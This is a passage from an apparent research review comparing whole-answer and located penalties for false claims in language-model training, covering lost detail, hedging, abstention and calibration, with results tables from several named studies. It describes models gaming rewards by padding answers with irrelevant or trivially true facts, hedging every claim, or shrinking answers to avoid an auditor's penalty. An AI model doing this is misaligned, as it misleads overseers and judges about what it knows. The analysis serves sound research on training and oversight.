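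If 2% is instead the average over all steps, clustering lowers the share of arguments with a falsehood, since the same number of errors falls in fewer arguments. Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.1 between whether one fact is wrong and whether the next is. In a simple model with that correlation, the 40-step argument contains a falsehood 51.7% of the time, and the extra penalty for length falls from 0.458 to about 0.43. If each false step is penalized separately, clustering doesn't change the expected total penalty.

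The error rate also isn't constant. In the biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the first 100 words are equally reliable at both lengths and facts are evenly spread, about 10.5% of the facts in the added 400 words were wrong, nearly twice the rate in the first 100. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model running out of facts it knows well. Neither an error planted in the first sentence nor a longer text beforehand made the rest less accurate. Asking for two topics at 200 words each instead of one at 400 raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. When later claims are more likely to be wrong, the formula with a constant e understates the penalty for length.

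Derivations may behave differently from biographies, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. On puzzles about rearranging a sequence, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. With a constant error rate per move, the second figure would have been 47%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes once their own earlier errors are in the text, and that thinking before answering reduces this effect. These follow-on errors don't make a transcript more likely to contain a falsehood, since it already contains one, but they increase the total penalty when the auditor penalizes each error.

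Many steps carry hardly any risk, however. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the n in the formula should count only the few points where a model could go seriously wrong, which they put at 5% to 10% of tokens. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and they concede that nobody has measured all the quantities together. If they are right, a 40-step argument with five risky steps and 35 safe ones carries about as much risk as a five-step argument in which every step is risky. A perfect learner would then have no reason to cut the safe steps.

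Extra steps can even lower the risk. Suppose the debater adds a sixth step to the five-step argument to check the others. This check catches half of the arguments that contain an error, and is itself wrong 2% of the time. If the debater corrects the errors it finds, the chance of a remaining falsehood drops from 9.6% to 6.7%. This works only if the auditor doesn't penalize a false statement that the debater later withdraws.

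Smaller steps are also easier to get right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy rises and then falls as a model splits a problem into more steps. On hard competition mathematics, the best length was 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on sums with 24 additions. It was right 96% of the time with 5 steps and 68% with 24. When they rewarded it for correct answers, with no penalty on length, it moved toward 5 steps. So a perfect learner may shorten its arguments even without an audit, but it would stop where further cuts cause more errors.

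Some evidence suggests that long reasoning is not mostly spent correcting mistakes. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the longest of several attempts at a question was on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that the length caused the errors, since a model that has gone wrong may keep writing because it is stuck.

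A judge who likes detail encourages saying more by raising G(n_L), which is why the critic's critiques grew longer in the early runs of Kenton and colleagues. But the judge's reward has a ceiling and the audit penalty need not have one, so a large enough penalty outweighs this preference.

Audits can also flag true claims. When people checked BALTO's automatic evaluator on 90 samples, 81.3% of the claims it marked as false were false, and it caught 92.4% of the false claims. If both figures held at e = 2%, the evaluator would wrongly flag about 0.43% of true steps. A debater who never made a mistake would then fail 16% of audits when its arguments had 40 steps and 2% when they had five, so it would still have a reason to be brief.

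### Telling the incentive from misattribution

If the policy is responding to the incentive to say less, it should cut the claims most likely to bring a penalty and keep the safe ones. Misattribution can make it avoid a style even where the style carries no extra risk. An experimenter could distinguish these causes by giving the footbridge debater a calculator, so that its arithmetic is almost never wrong but the figures it quotes from memory sometimes are. The incentive would then make the debater drop or blur the remembered figures and keep the arithmetic. If the arithmetic also disappears from true arguments on the same questions, and the judge values it as much as before, misattribution is the more likely cause.

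The experimenter needs to measure each step's risk before training, for instance by sampling the step many times and counting how often the auditor flags it. The count should include false alarms, because they bring the debater the same penalty as real errors. Ellinger and Groh made a comparable measurement using the original model's confidence. After training, all four of their models gave coarser answers more often where the original model had been unsure. The incentive would produce the same pattern, but these models learned it by imitating training answers, which for dates and places stated the most precise value that at least 16 of 20 sampled answers supported. The result therefore shows that models can learn to be vague selectively, but not that penalties teach them to.

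Located penalties change the incentive as well as the blame, which complicates comparing them with whole-output penalties. Deducting 100 per false step penalizes length more heavily, which could hide a reduction in misattribution. Deducting about 65 instead would make the expected penalty for going from 5 to 40 steps the same as under the whole-output penalty. The experimenter could also make audits rarer and the penalty proportionally larger. This would leave the incentive unchanged but increase the noise that lets harmless styles drift, so the incentive could not explain any extra loss of style.

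## Experiments on factual detail: whole-answer penalties against located ones

Several research groups have trained two copies of the same language model on factual questions, penalizing the whole answer in one and only the false part in the other. These experiments are the most direct evidence on misattribution. Most of them count the claims that remain in an answer, so they cover technical detail better than hedging or the structure of an argument.

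### Leaving true sentences out of the update

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted DPO so that it doesn't penalise true sentences in a rejected answer. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a second model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence as correct or incorrect. They used the answer with the highest share of correct sentences as the preferred answer in a pair and the one with the lowest share as the rejected answer.

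For a sentence s, let m(s) be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the original model. Ordinary DPO trains the policy to increase the difference

(sum of m(s) over the preferred answer) − (sum of m(s) over the rejected answer).

Mask-DPO counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and only the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. Suppose a preferred footbridge transcript has nine true sentences and one false one, and a rejected transcript has six true and four false. Ordinary DPO trains the model toward all ten sentences of the preferred transcript, including the false one, and away from all ten of the rejected transcript, including the six true ones. Mask-DPO trains it toward only the nine true sentences in the preferred transcript and away from only the four false ones in the rejected transcript.

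Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics that did not appear in training. The counts for the trained models are averages over repeated runs, so some are not whole numbers. The counts for the original model come from a single run.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct | Correct facts per answer (FactScore) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
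| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 5.95 |
| Ordinary DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.4% | 5.71 |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.5% | 5.90 |

Ordinary DPO reduced the number of incorrect sentences by 57% and correct ones by only 3%, so penalizing whole answers removed little true content here. Mask-DPO reduced the number of incorrect sentences by 66% and produced 19% more correct sentences than the original model.

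The mask's advantage nearly disappears under FactScore, which splits an answer into small facts and checks each against Wikipedia. The masked model gave 5.90 correct facts per answer and the unmasked one 5.71, both slightly fewer than the original model. FactScore is a more independent measure than ANAH-v2, which was also used to choose the training pairs and create the mask.

The number of correct sentences also varies a lot between runs. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained the model with the mask on two randomly chosen groups of topics. One run ended with 566 correct sentences and the other with 454, though the shares of correct sentences differed by only half a point. The mask's effect on the number of correct sentences, 101, is smaller than this 112-sentence gap between runs, while its effect on the share, nine points, is much larger than the half-point difference. The results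 therefore support the claim that masking makes answers more accurate, but give only weak evidence that it preserves true content.

On biographies, a task the model had not trained on, correct facts fell from 16.83 to 12.16 per answer even with the mask, while incorrect facts fell from 31.57 to 15.24. Correct facts made up about 22% of the net reduction, compared with 35% of the facts in the original biographies, so the reduction fell somewhat more heavily on incorrect facts. The incentive to say less would produce this pattern, and a mask does not remove that incentive.

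FactTune, a DPO method without a mask, kept 15.93 correct facts on the same biographies but also 23.97 incorrect ones. The two methods differ in more than the mask, because FactTune chose its training pairs with FactScore instead of ANAH-v2.

The mask does not prevent styles from also spreading through the preferred answers. In one variant, the model wrote its preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt and its rejected answers without one. After training, it wrote 877 correct and 1,347 incorrect sentences on the test questions. It had written less than half as many before training, and a larger share of them were correct. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the prompts caused the problem. The preferred answers probably contained more detail because the model could copy it from the document, and training then taught the model to write at that level of detail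 without a document.

### Credit for individual tokens

The BALTO method, introduced earlier, locates errors more precisely than Mask-DPO. An evaluator model compares an answer with the supplied documents, lists its factual claims, and marks the smallest part of each false claim that makes it false. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, only the tokens of the percentage are penalized, and the rest of that claim gets neither penalty nor credit. Tokens in true claims share credit equal to the total penalty. An answer without false claims produces no update, so the model isn't rewarded for adding safe but unnecessary facts.

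Li and colleagues tested BALTO on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions. In their pilot with Qwen3-8B, an average of only 2.77% of tokens were wrong (median 1.87%), but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one answer with a falsehood. A reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for any other would therefore often penalize answers that were almost entirely right.

Faithfulness here is the share of answers that contain no false claims. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the original model's answer to the same question.

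| Training of Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval | Faithfulness (%) | Informativeness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answer, 1 or 0 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Whole answer, share of claims that are true | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| BALTO, no credit for true tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| BALTO, credit of 0.3 for each true token | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| BALTO, credit of 1 for each true token | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| BALTO, penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
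| BALTO, evaluator misses 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| BALTO, evaluator blames 20% of true tokens | 76.5 | 43.4 |

Before training, the model's faithfulness was 34.6%. BALTO did better than both whole-answer rewards on both measures, but this depended on the credit for true tokens. Without that credit, the located penalty preserved slightly less than the 1-or-0 reward did and left more answers with falsehoods. This fits the earlier argument that an incentive to say less remains even when the penalty falls on the right tokens.

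Too much credit also causes problems. With a fixed credit of 0.3, writing a factual token raises the expected reward whenever the token is less than about 23% likely to be wrong. With a credit of 1, the threshold is 50%. With either setting, the model made more claims and far more errors than with BALTO. On FinLLM-Eval, the larger credit harmed faithfulness less than the smaller one, contrary to the simple account. On ConFiQA, a set of questions with documents that contradict well-known facts, the larger credit did more harm, with faithfulness falling from 84.0% at a credit of 0.3 to 76.3% at a credit of 1.

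The cleanest test of misattribution in this study penalizes the whole false claim. It uses the same evaluator and balancing rule as BALTO, but penalizes the correct words around an error as well as the error itself. Informativeness dropped by 11 points and faithfulness by 10. Penalizing a few extra words in each false claim was enough to cause these drops, and Mask-DPO goes further by penalizing the whole sentence.

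In the mislabelling test, Li and colleagues changed the evaluator's labels at random. Leaving a fifth of the wrong tokens unmarked did little damage, while marking a fifth of the true ones as wrong lowered informativeness by 14.5 points and faithfulness by 16. They conclude that marking true tokens as wrong does more harm than missing errors. However, the second change affects far more tokens. In an answer with 4 wrong tokens and 80 true ones, it affects 16 tokens, while the first affects about one.

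Because of BALTO's balancing rule, random mislabelling leaves the average push on true tokens unchanged but makes each individual push much larger. In that example, BALTO normally gives each true token +0.05. After mislabelling, 20 tokens get −1, 16 of them true, and the remaining 64 true tokens share a credit of 20, or about +0.31 each. The average over all 80 true tokens is (64 × 0.3125 − 16)/80, which is still 0.05. Training still lost detail, probably because the larger pushes added noise, though limits on how far one update can move a probability may have contributed.

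Li and colleagues' measure of informativeness counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model scores lower when it deletes false ones. On FinLLM-Eval, a model that reproduced every original answer with only the false claims removed would score 34.6%, because only that share of the original answers contained no false claims. The measure also treats an answer with one claim fewer than the original the same as an answer with no claims. The drop from 57.9% with BALTO to 39.1% with the 1-or-0 reward could therefore reflect large cuts or very small ones.

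### The type of score and the place of the blame

Comparing results across all of Li and colleagues' data sets helps separate the two causes. RAGTruth is a collection of tasks in which the model should answer from supplied documents.

| Informativeness (%) | Whole answer, 1 or 0 | Whole answer, share true | BALTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
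| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 73.8 | 71.1 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B | 39.1 | 51.1 | 57.9 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 67.7 | 63.4 |

The 1-or-0 reward averages 53.7%, the proportional reward 66.1% and BALTO 69.1%. Making the score proportional therefore accounts for most of the difference between the 1-or-0 reward and BALTO, even though GRPO still applies that score to the whole answer.

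The theory that whole-answer penalties encourage shorter answers predicts a gap like this. A longer answer is less likely to be entirely true, but if each claim is equally likely to be false, the expected share of true claims is the same at every length. A reward proportional to that share therefore removes most of the incentive to be brief, even though it doesn't identify which claims are false. On these tasks, that incentive seems to have reduced detail more than blaming the wrong claims did.

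The comparison is imperfect because a proportional score also contains more information. When all eight answers to a question include a falsehood, the 1-or-0 reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. The proportional reward still distinguishes an answer with one error from an answer with six. BALTO changes the incentive as well as where the penalty falls, because it gives credit for true tokens.

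In the three rows where the proportional reward kept more claims than BALTO, BALTO's faithfulness was 6 to 11 points higher, so some of the claims missing from BALTO's answers may have been false. Extra claims also aren't always useful. With Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, the proportional reward produced more claims than the 1-or-0 reward, but a judge model preferred its answers to BALTO's only 37.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the 1-or-0 model's answers.

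Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary DPO on pairs of almost identical answers. Each pair contained an answer from the original model and a copy in which a larger model had corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. Informativeness on RAGTruth fell to 11.6% with DPO, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen answers, gave 66.7% with the same corrected copies. Given Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement, one would expect DPO to fail in this way on such similar pairs. The larger model could also delete sentences it was unable to repair, so Qwen3-8B may have learned to prefer shorter answers too.

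FSPO, a method by Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng, combines whole-answer and located credit. In the version that Li and colleagues used as a baseline, the share of true claims determines an answer's advantage. FSPO then reverses the advantage's sign for true claims in below-average answers and for false claims in above-average ones. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% for informativeness on FinLLM-Eval but only 59.4% for faithfulness. Every true claim gets positive credit and nothing limits the total, which may explain why the model kept so many claims, much as it did with fixed credits.

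*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a located method called RLFH. The policy breaks its own answer into statements, checks each one against Wikipedia and rates how informative it is. The reward for a statement's truth goes to the statement's last token. Each sentence can also earn a reward for being informative, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing to answer or answering very briefly.

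Even so, Qwen2.5-7B gave 16% to 20% fewer correct facts after this training on each of three test sets. On biographies, correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5 and incorrect ones from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama-3.1-8B lost much less, with correct facts on biographies falling from 17.6 to 17.3. On one set of short questions, its correct facts rose from 4.57 to 6.23. The same located reward preserved detail in one model and reduced it in another, so where the penalty falls can't be the only thing that matters.

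### True facts that do not answer the question

Counting true claims can also hide a loss of useful detail. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, scores the whole answer by combining the accuracy term, the detail bonus (weighted by λ) and a relevance bonus of 0.1 when a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate in the last column is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's.

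| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

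Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers when it was rewarded for factuality alone. The accuracy-only row does not fit that warning well, because supported claims rose. The accuracy term gives longer answers a small advantage, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The drop in win rate to 43.5% suggests another reason. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that some of the added facts had little to do with the question. The model may have replaced risky, specific claims with safe, general ones. An answer about the footbridge could gain ten true statements about the history of steel, lose its load calculation, and still score higher on a count of supported claims. The relevance bonus raised the win rate to 54.4% with almost the same number of supported claims as under the accuracy-only reward.

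The detail bonus was very small at λ = 0.01. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1. A bonus that small seems unlikely to have produced eight more claims, so part of the difference between those two rows may be chance variation between training runs.

One of their methods, used before the reinforcement learning, did reduce detail. They had the original model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the most accurate one, and supported claims fell to 17.5. Choosing by accuracy favours short answers, so a model can learn brevity from these examples without any penalty. Their main model started from this version, and reinforcement learning with the accuracy and relevance terms brought supported claims back up to 29.0.

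They had to guard against the same effect when they used DPO. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can train a model to be brief instead of accurate. To prevent this, they used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The resulting model did not become brief, and it gave 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the original. But its answers were less useful, with a win rate of 37.8%.

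### A whole-answer reward that kept the true claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reported that a simple whole-answer reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), removed false claims and left almost all the true ones. A program retrieves passages from web pages about the question, and a larger model checks the complete answer against them. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. GRPO then applies the result to every token, as usual.

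On biographies, training reduced Qwen3-8B's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had cut claims at random, correct claims would have fallen by about 4.8 instead of 0.2. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests, the trained model wrote shorter answers and its win rate went from 54.7% to 53.9%.

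They also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to the share of supported claims, as measured by the VeriScore checking procedure. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 42.2%. The model had learned to write irrelevant facts or vague statements that were trivially true. The 1-or-0 reward was clearly better than the proportional one in this study, whereas the proportional reward usually preserved more on Li and colleagues' measure. The padding may explain part of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues count every claim whether or not it helps answer the question.

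Chen, Asai and colleagues limited how far the model could change. They subtracted a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the original model's. If β is the weight of this penalty, π₀ the original model and R(y) the reward, the policy with the best possible total gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

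All passing answers get the same factor, which at β = 0.001 is e^1000 times the factor for failing answers. The ideal policy is therefore the original model with the failing answers removed. If 60% of the original model's passing answers to a question contained a hedge, 60% of the ideal policy's answers would contain one. In principle, then, a KL penalty preserves styles that are unrelated to failure.

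Long answers don't get the same protection if they fail more often than short ones. When half the original answers are long and 30% of those fail, compared with 10% of the short ones, about 44% of the ideal policy's answers are long. If nearly every long answer contains an error, almost no long answers remain, however much true content they held.

Real training runs end far from this ideal. In one ablation, β = 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval win rate, while β = 0.003 prevented this. The ideal policy is practically the same at both values, because the factor at 0.003 is still about e^333, so the difference must come from how the policy changes during training. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, so a setting that works for one model may be too weak for another.

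They also stopped training when a checkpoint had lost more than 10% on any of ten benchmarks of general ability, including AlpacaEval. This makes the final results less likely to show a collapse into short answers. A developer could use the same precaution, but the preserved quality comes partly from the stopping rule, not only from the reward.

### Why the two yes-or-no rewards gave different results

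Binary RAR and the 1-or-0 reward in the BALTO experiments are similar, but they penalize different things. Binary RAR fails an answer only when the retrieved pages contradict it, so a claim that the pages don't mention is not penalized. Li and colleagues' evaluator also counts unsupported claims as false, which makes sense for tasks where every statement should come from a supplied document. Binary RAR trains a model that answers from memory, and a few web pages will not cover every true claim the model might make, so the same rule would have penalized many true claims.

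The lenient standard cannot be the whole explanation. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a proportional reward that counted only contradictions, and the model still drifted toward less relevant statements and did worse on AlpacaEval. In another run, they gave an answer a reward of 1 if at least half of its claims had support and 0 otherwise, and quality again declined. They attribute Binary RAR's success to judging the whole answer without partial credit. But none of these runs combined a single 1-or-0 score with Li and colleagues' stricter standard, under which one unsupported claim fails an answer.

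The control on drift also differed. Li and colleagues' objective for the whole-answer baselines limits the size of each update but has no KL term, and they describe no rule for stopping training when general ability declines. Answers became so short in the Binary RAR ablation with a weak KL penalty that this difference alone could account for much of the lost detail.

The two groups also define a loss differently. Binary RAR reduced biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, so very few would have had as many claims as the original, and the model would have scored very low on Li and colleagues' measure. Chen, Asai and colleagues treated the same change as a success because the biographies kept their correct claims. Counting the correct claims in the answers from Li and colleagues' 1-or-0 baseline would show how much of the conflict comes from measurement.

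Finally, the original answers contained very different amounts of error. About 71% of the claims in the biographies were wrong, so the model could shorten them by more than half and lose almost no true content. In the financial answers from FinLLM-Eval, less than 3% of the tokens were wrong on average, so removing the errors would hardly shorten an answer, and a much shorter answer would have to omit true content. A long technical argument with one false step is closer to the financial answers than to the biographies.

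## Experiments on hedging: what penalties do to admissions of uncertainty

Counting claims doesn't measure how confidently the debater made them. If the debater changes "the yield strength is probably 355 megapascals" to "the yield strength is 355 megapascals", the count stays the same.

### Why hedges can become rarer or more common

How a penalty affects hedging depends on how the auditor treats hedged claims that turn out to be false. If the auditor penalizes a wrong "probably 355" as much as a wrong "355", the penalty doesn't directly push the policy to add or drop the hedge. But hedges and errors tend to occur together, so penalizing errors can also make hedges rarer, even in true arguments, through shared parameters and chance patterns.

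If the auditor forgives hedged errors, the same penalty encourages hedging. Suppose an unhedged false claim has an expected penalty of 1, a hedged false claim has none, and each hedge lowers the debater's expected reward by k because the judge finds it less convincing. The debater then benefits from hedging any claim whose probability of being false is greater than k. With k = 0.05, it hedges claims that are more than 5% likely to be wrong, which helps the judge. With k = 0, it benefits from hedging every claim that has any chance of being wrong, so the judge can no longer use the hedges to identify which figure to doubt.

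*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that write image captions, includes a safeguard against this kind of blanket hedging. It limits the number of uncertain phrases in each caption according to the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) for each phrase over the limit. One extra hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The multiplier applies whether or not the hedges were warranted, so it is also a whole-output penalty on a style.

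### The confidence at which answering pays

Abstention is easier to analyse than hedging because the model makes no claim at all. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false answer earns −c. A model that has a probability q of being right expects q − c × (1 − q) from answering. This is greater than 0 when

q > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Expected score for answering at 70% confidence |
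| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. If audits are rare, the penalty to consider is the expected penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with penalties for wrong answers and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

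In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the case c = 0 to explain why models keep guessing after training. When a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

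"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. A single model can then score best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the threshold is hidden, the model can't make that adjustment, and whether a model that answers readily outscores a more cautious one depends on the penalty.

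### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Training on mathematics often uses this grading with c = 0. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Abstaining brought no deduction, but it scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess had some chance of scoring 1. That difference can explain the drop in abstentions without any misattribution.

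They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and didn't change on the harder MATH-500. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the 99% figure could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions. Two reviewers checked a sample of the modified problems and found that about 87% met the requirements, so training may have rewarded the model for giving up on some solvable ones.

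In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly varied the reward for abstaining. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
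| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Abstentions rise with the reward for them, as the rule predicts. The rule also predicts which answers the model should give up. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Abstentions rose by 9.7 points and correct answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the answers lost were correct. When the reward rose from −1 to −0.5, the share was 17%, also within the predicted range. From −0.5 to 0, it was 13%, below the predicted minimum of 25%. These figures are rough because they compare separate training runs, but the model seems to have responded to the size of the incentive and not only to its direction.

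The way GRPO calculates advantages explains why abstention nearly vanished in the −1 row. Suppose a group of eight answers contains two correct, two abstaining and four wrong. If abstaining earns −1, the abstentions get an advantage of −0.5 before normalization, the same as the errors. If it earns 0, they get +0.25 and the errors get −0.75. In a group with no correct answers, the −1 setting gives every answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the questions on which it should have abstained. With the 0 setting, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, which is equivalent to the 50% threshold.

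The Binary RAR method, which Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested on short questions, is even more lenient toward abstention. "I don't know" earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts no document. A policy that maximized only this reward would abstain unless it was certain. The KL penalty counters this by keeping the policy close to the original model, which seldom abstained.

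After training, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 27.6% of questions, down from 60.6%, averaged over PopQA (facts about entities) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA ones. It got 40.2% of the PopQA questions it answered right, compared with 22.3% before. The reported figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0% of all PopQA questions and from about 48.8% to 44.2% of all GPQA questions, a small loss given how often the model abstained. When the prompt required a best guess, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the original (20.6% compared with 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% compared with 48.2% on GPQA), which shows that it could still produce correct answers it had been withholding.

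### Whether models abstain on the right questions

Despite these results, a model might still be abstaining more often on every kind of question. To check this, Wei and colleagues looked at questions that almost no method answered correctly. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, their model abstained on 84.5% of these, compared with 24.0% overall. Although it had trained only on factual questions, it abstained on only 2.7% of the math problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy there was slightly higher than before.

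R-Tuning, which teaches abstention by imitation, failed the same test badly. Wei and colleagues asked the original model each training question 256 times, and if every answer was wrong, they made "I don't know" the answer to imitate. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems, most of which the original model could solve.

The three-valued reward also suppressed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered without retrieved documents on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its correct answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, so it still scored better under the reward.

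Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what makes a model say "I don't know" selectively. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions. On new questions, that copy abstained more often when the question was less familiar. They trained another copy with the same number of "I don't know" labels but did not target the unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity.

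Reinforcement learning produced the same selectivity when abstaining earned more than a wrong answer. With rewards of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 60% confidence, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed instead.

This is evidence that training can change how often a model admits uncertainty in some cases without changing it in others. But the comparison between the two fine-tuned copies also shows that the model needs a signal that distinguishes the cases. If audits fail hedged transcripts for reasons unrelated to the hedges, the policy's situation is more like that of the copy with the badly placed labels, and its hedging could change on both familiar and unfamiliar matters.

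### Scoring the confidence a model states

A model can also give an answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and rewarded it with

R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model that is 70% sure expects 0.49 if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

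Some measures of confidence would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of about −0.23 if it states 10% confidence. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

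| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets (%) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
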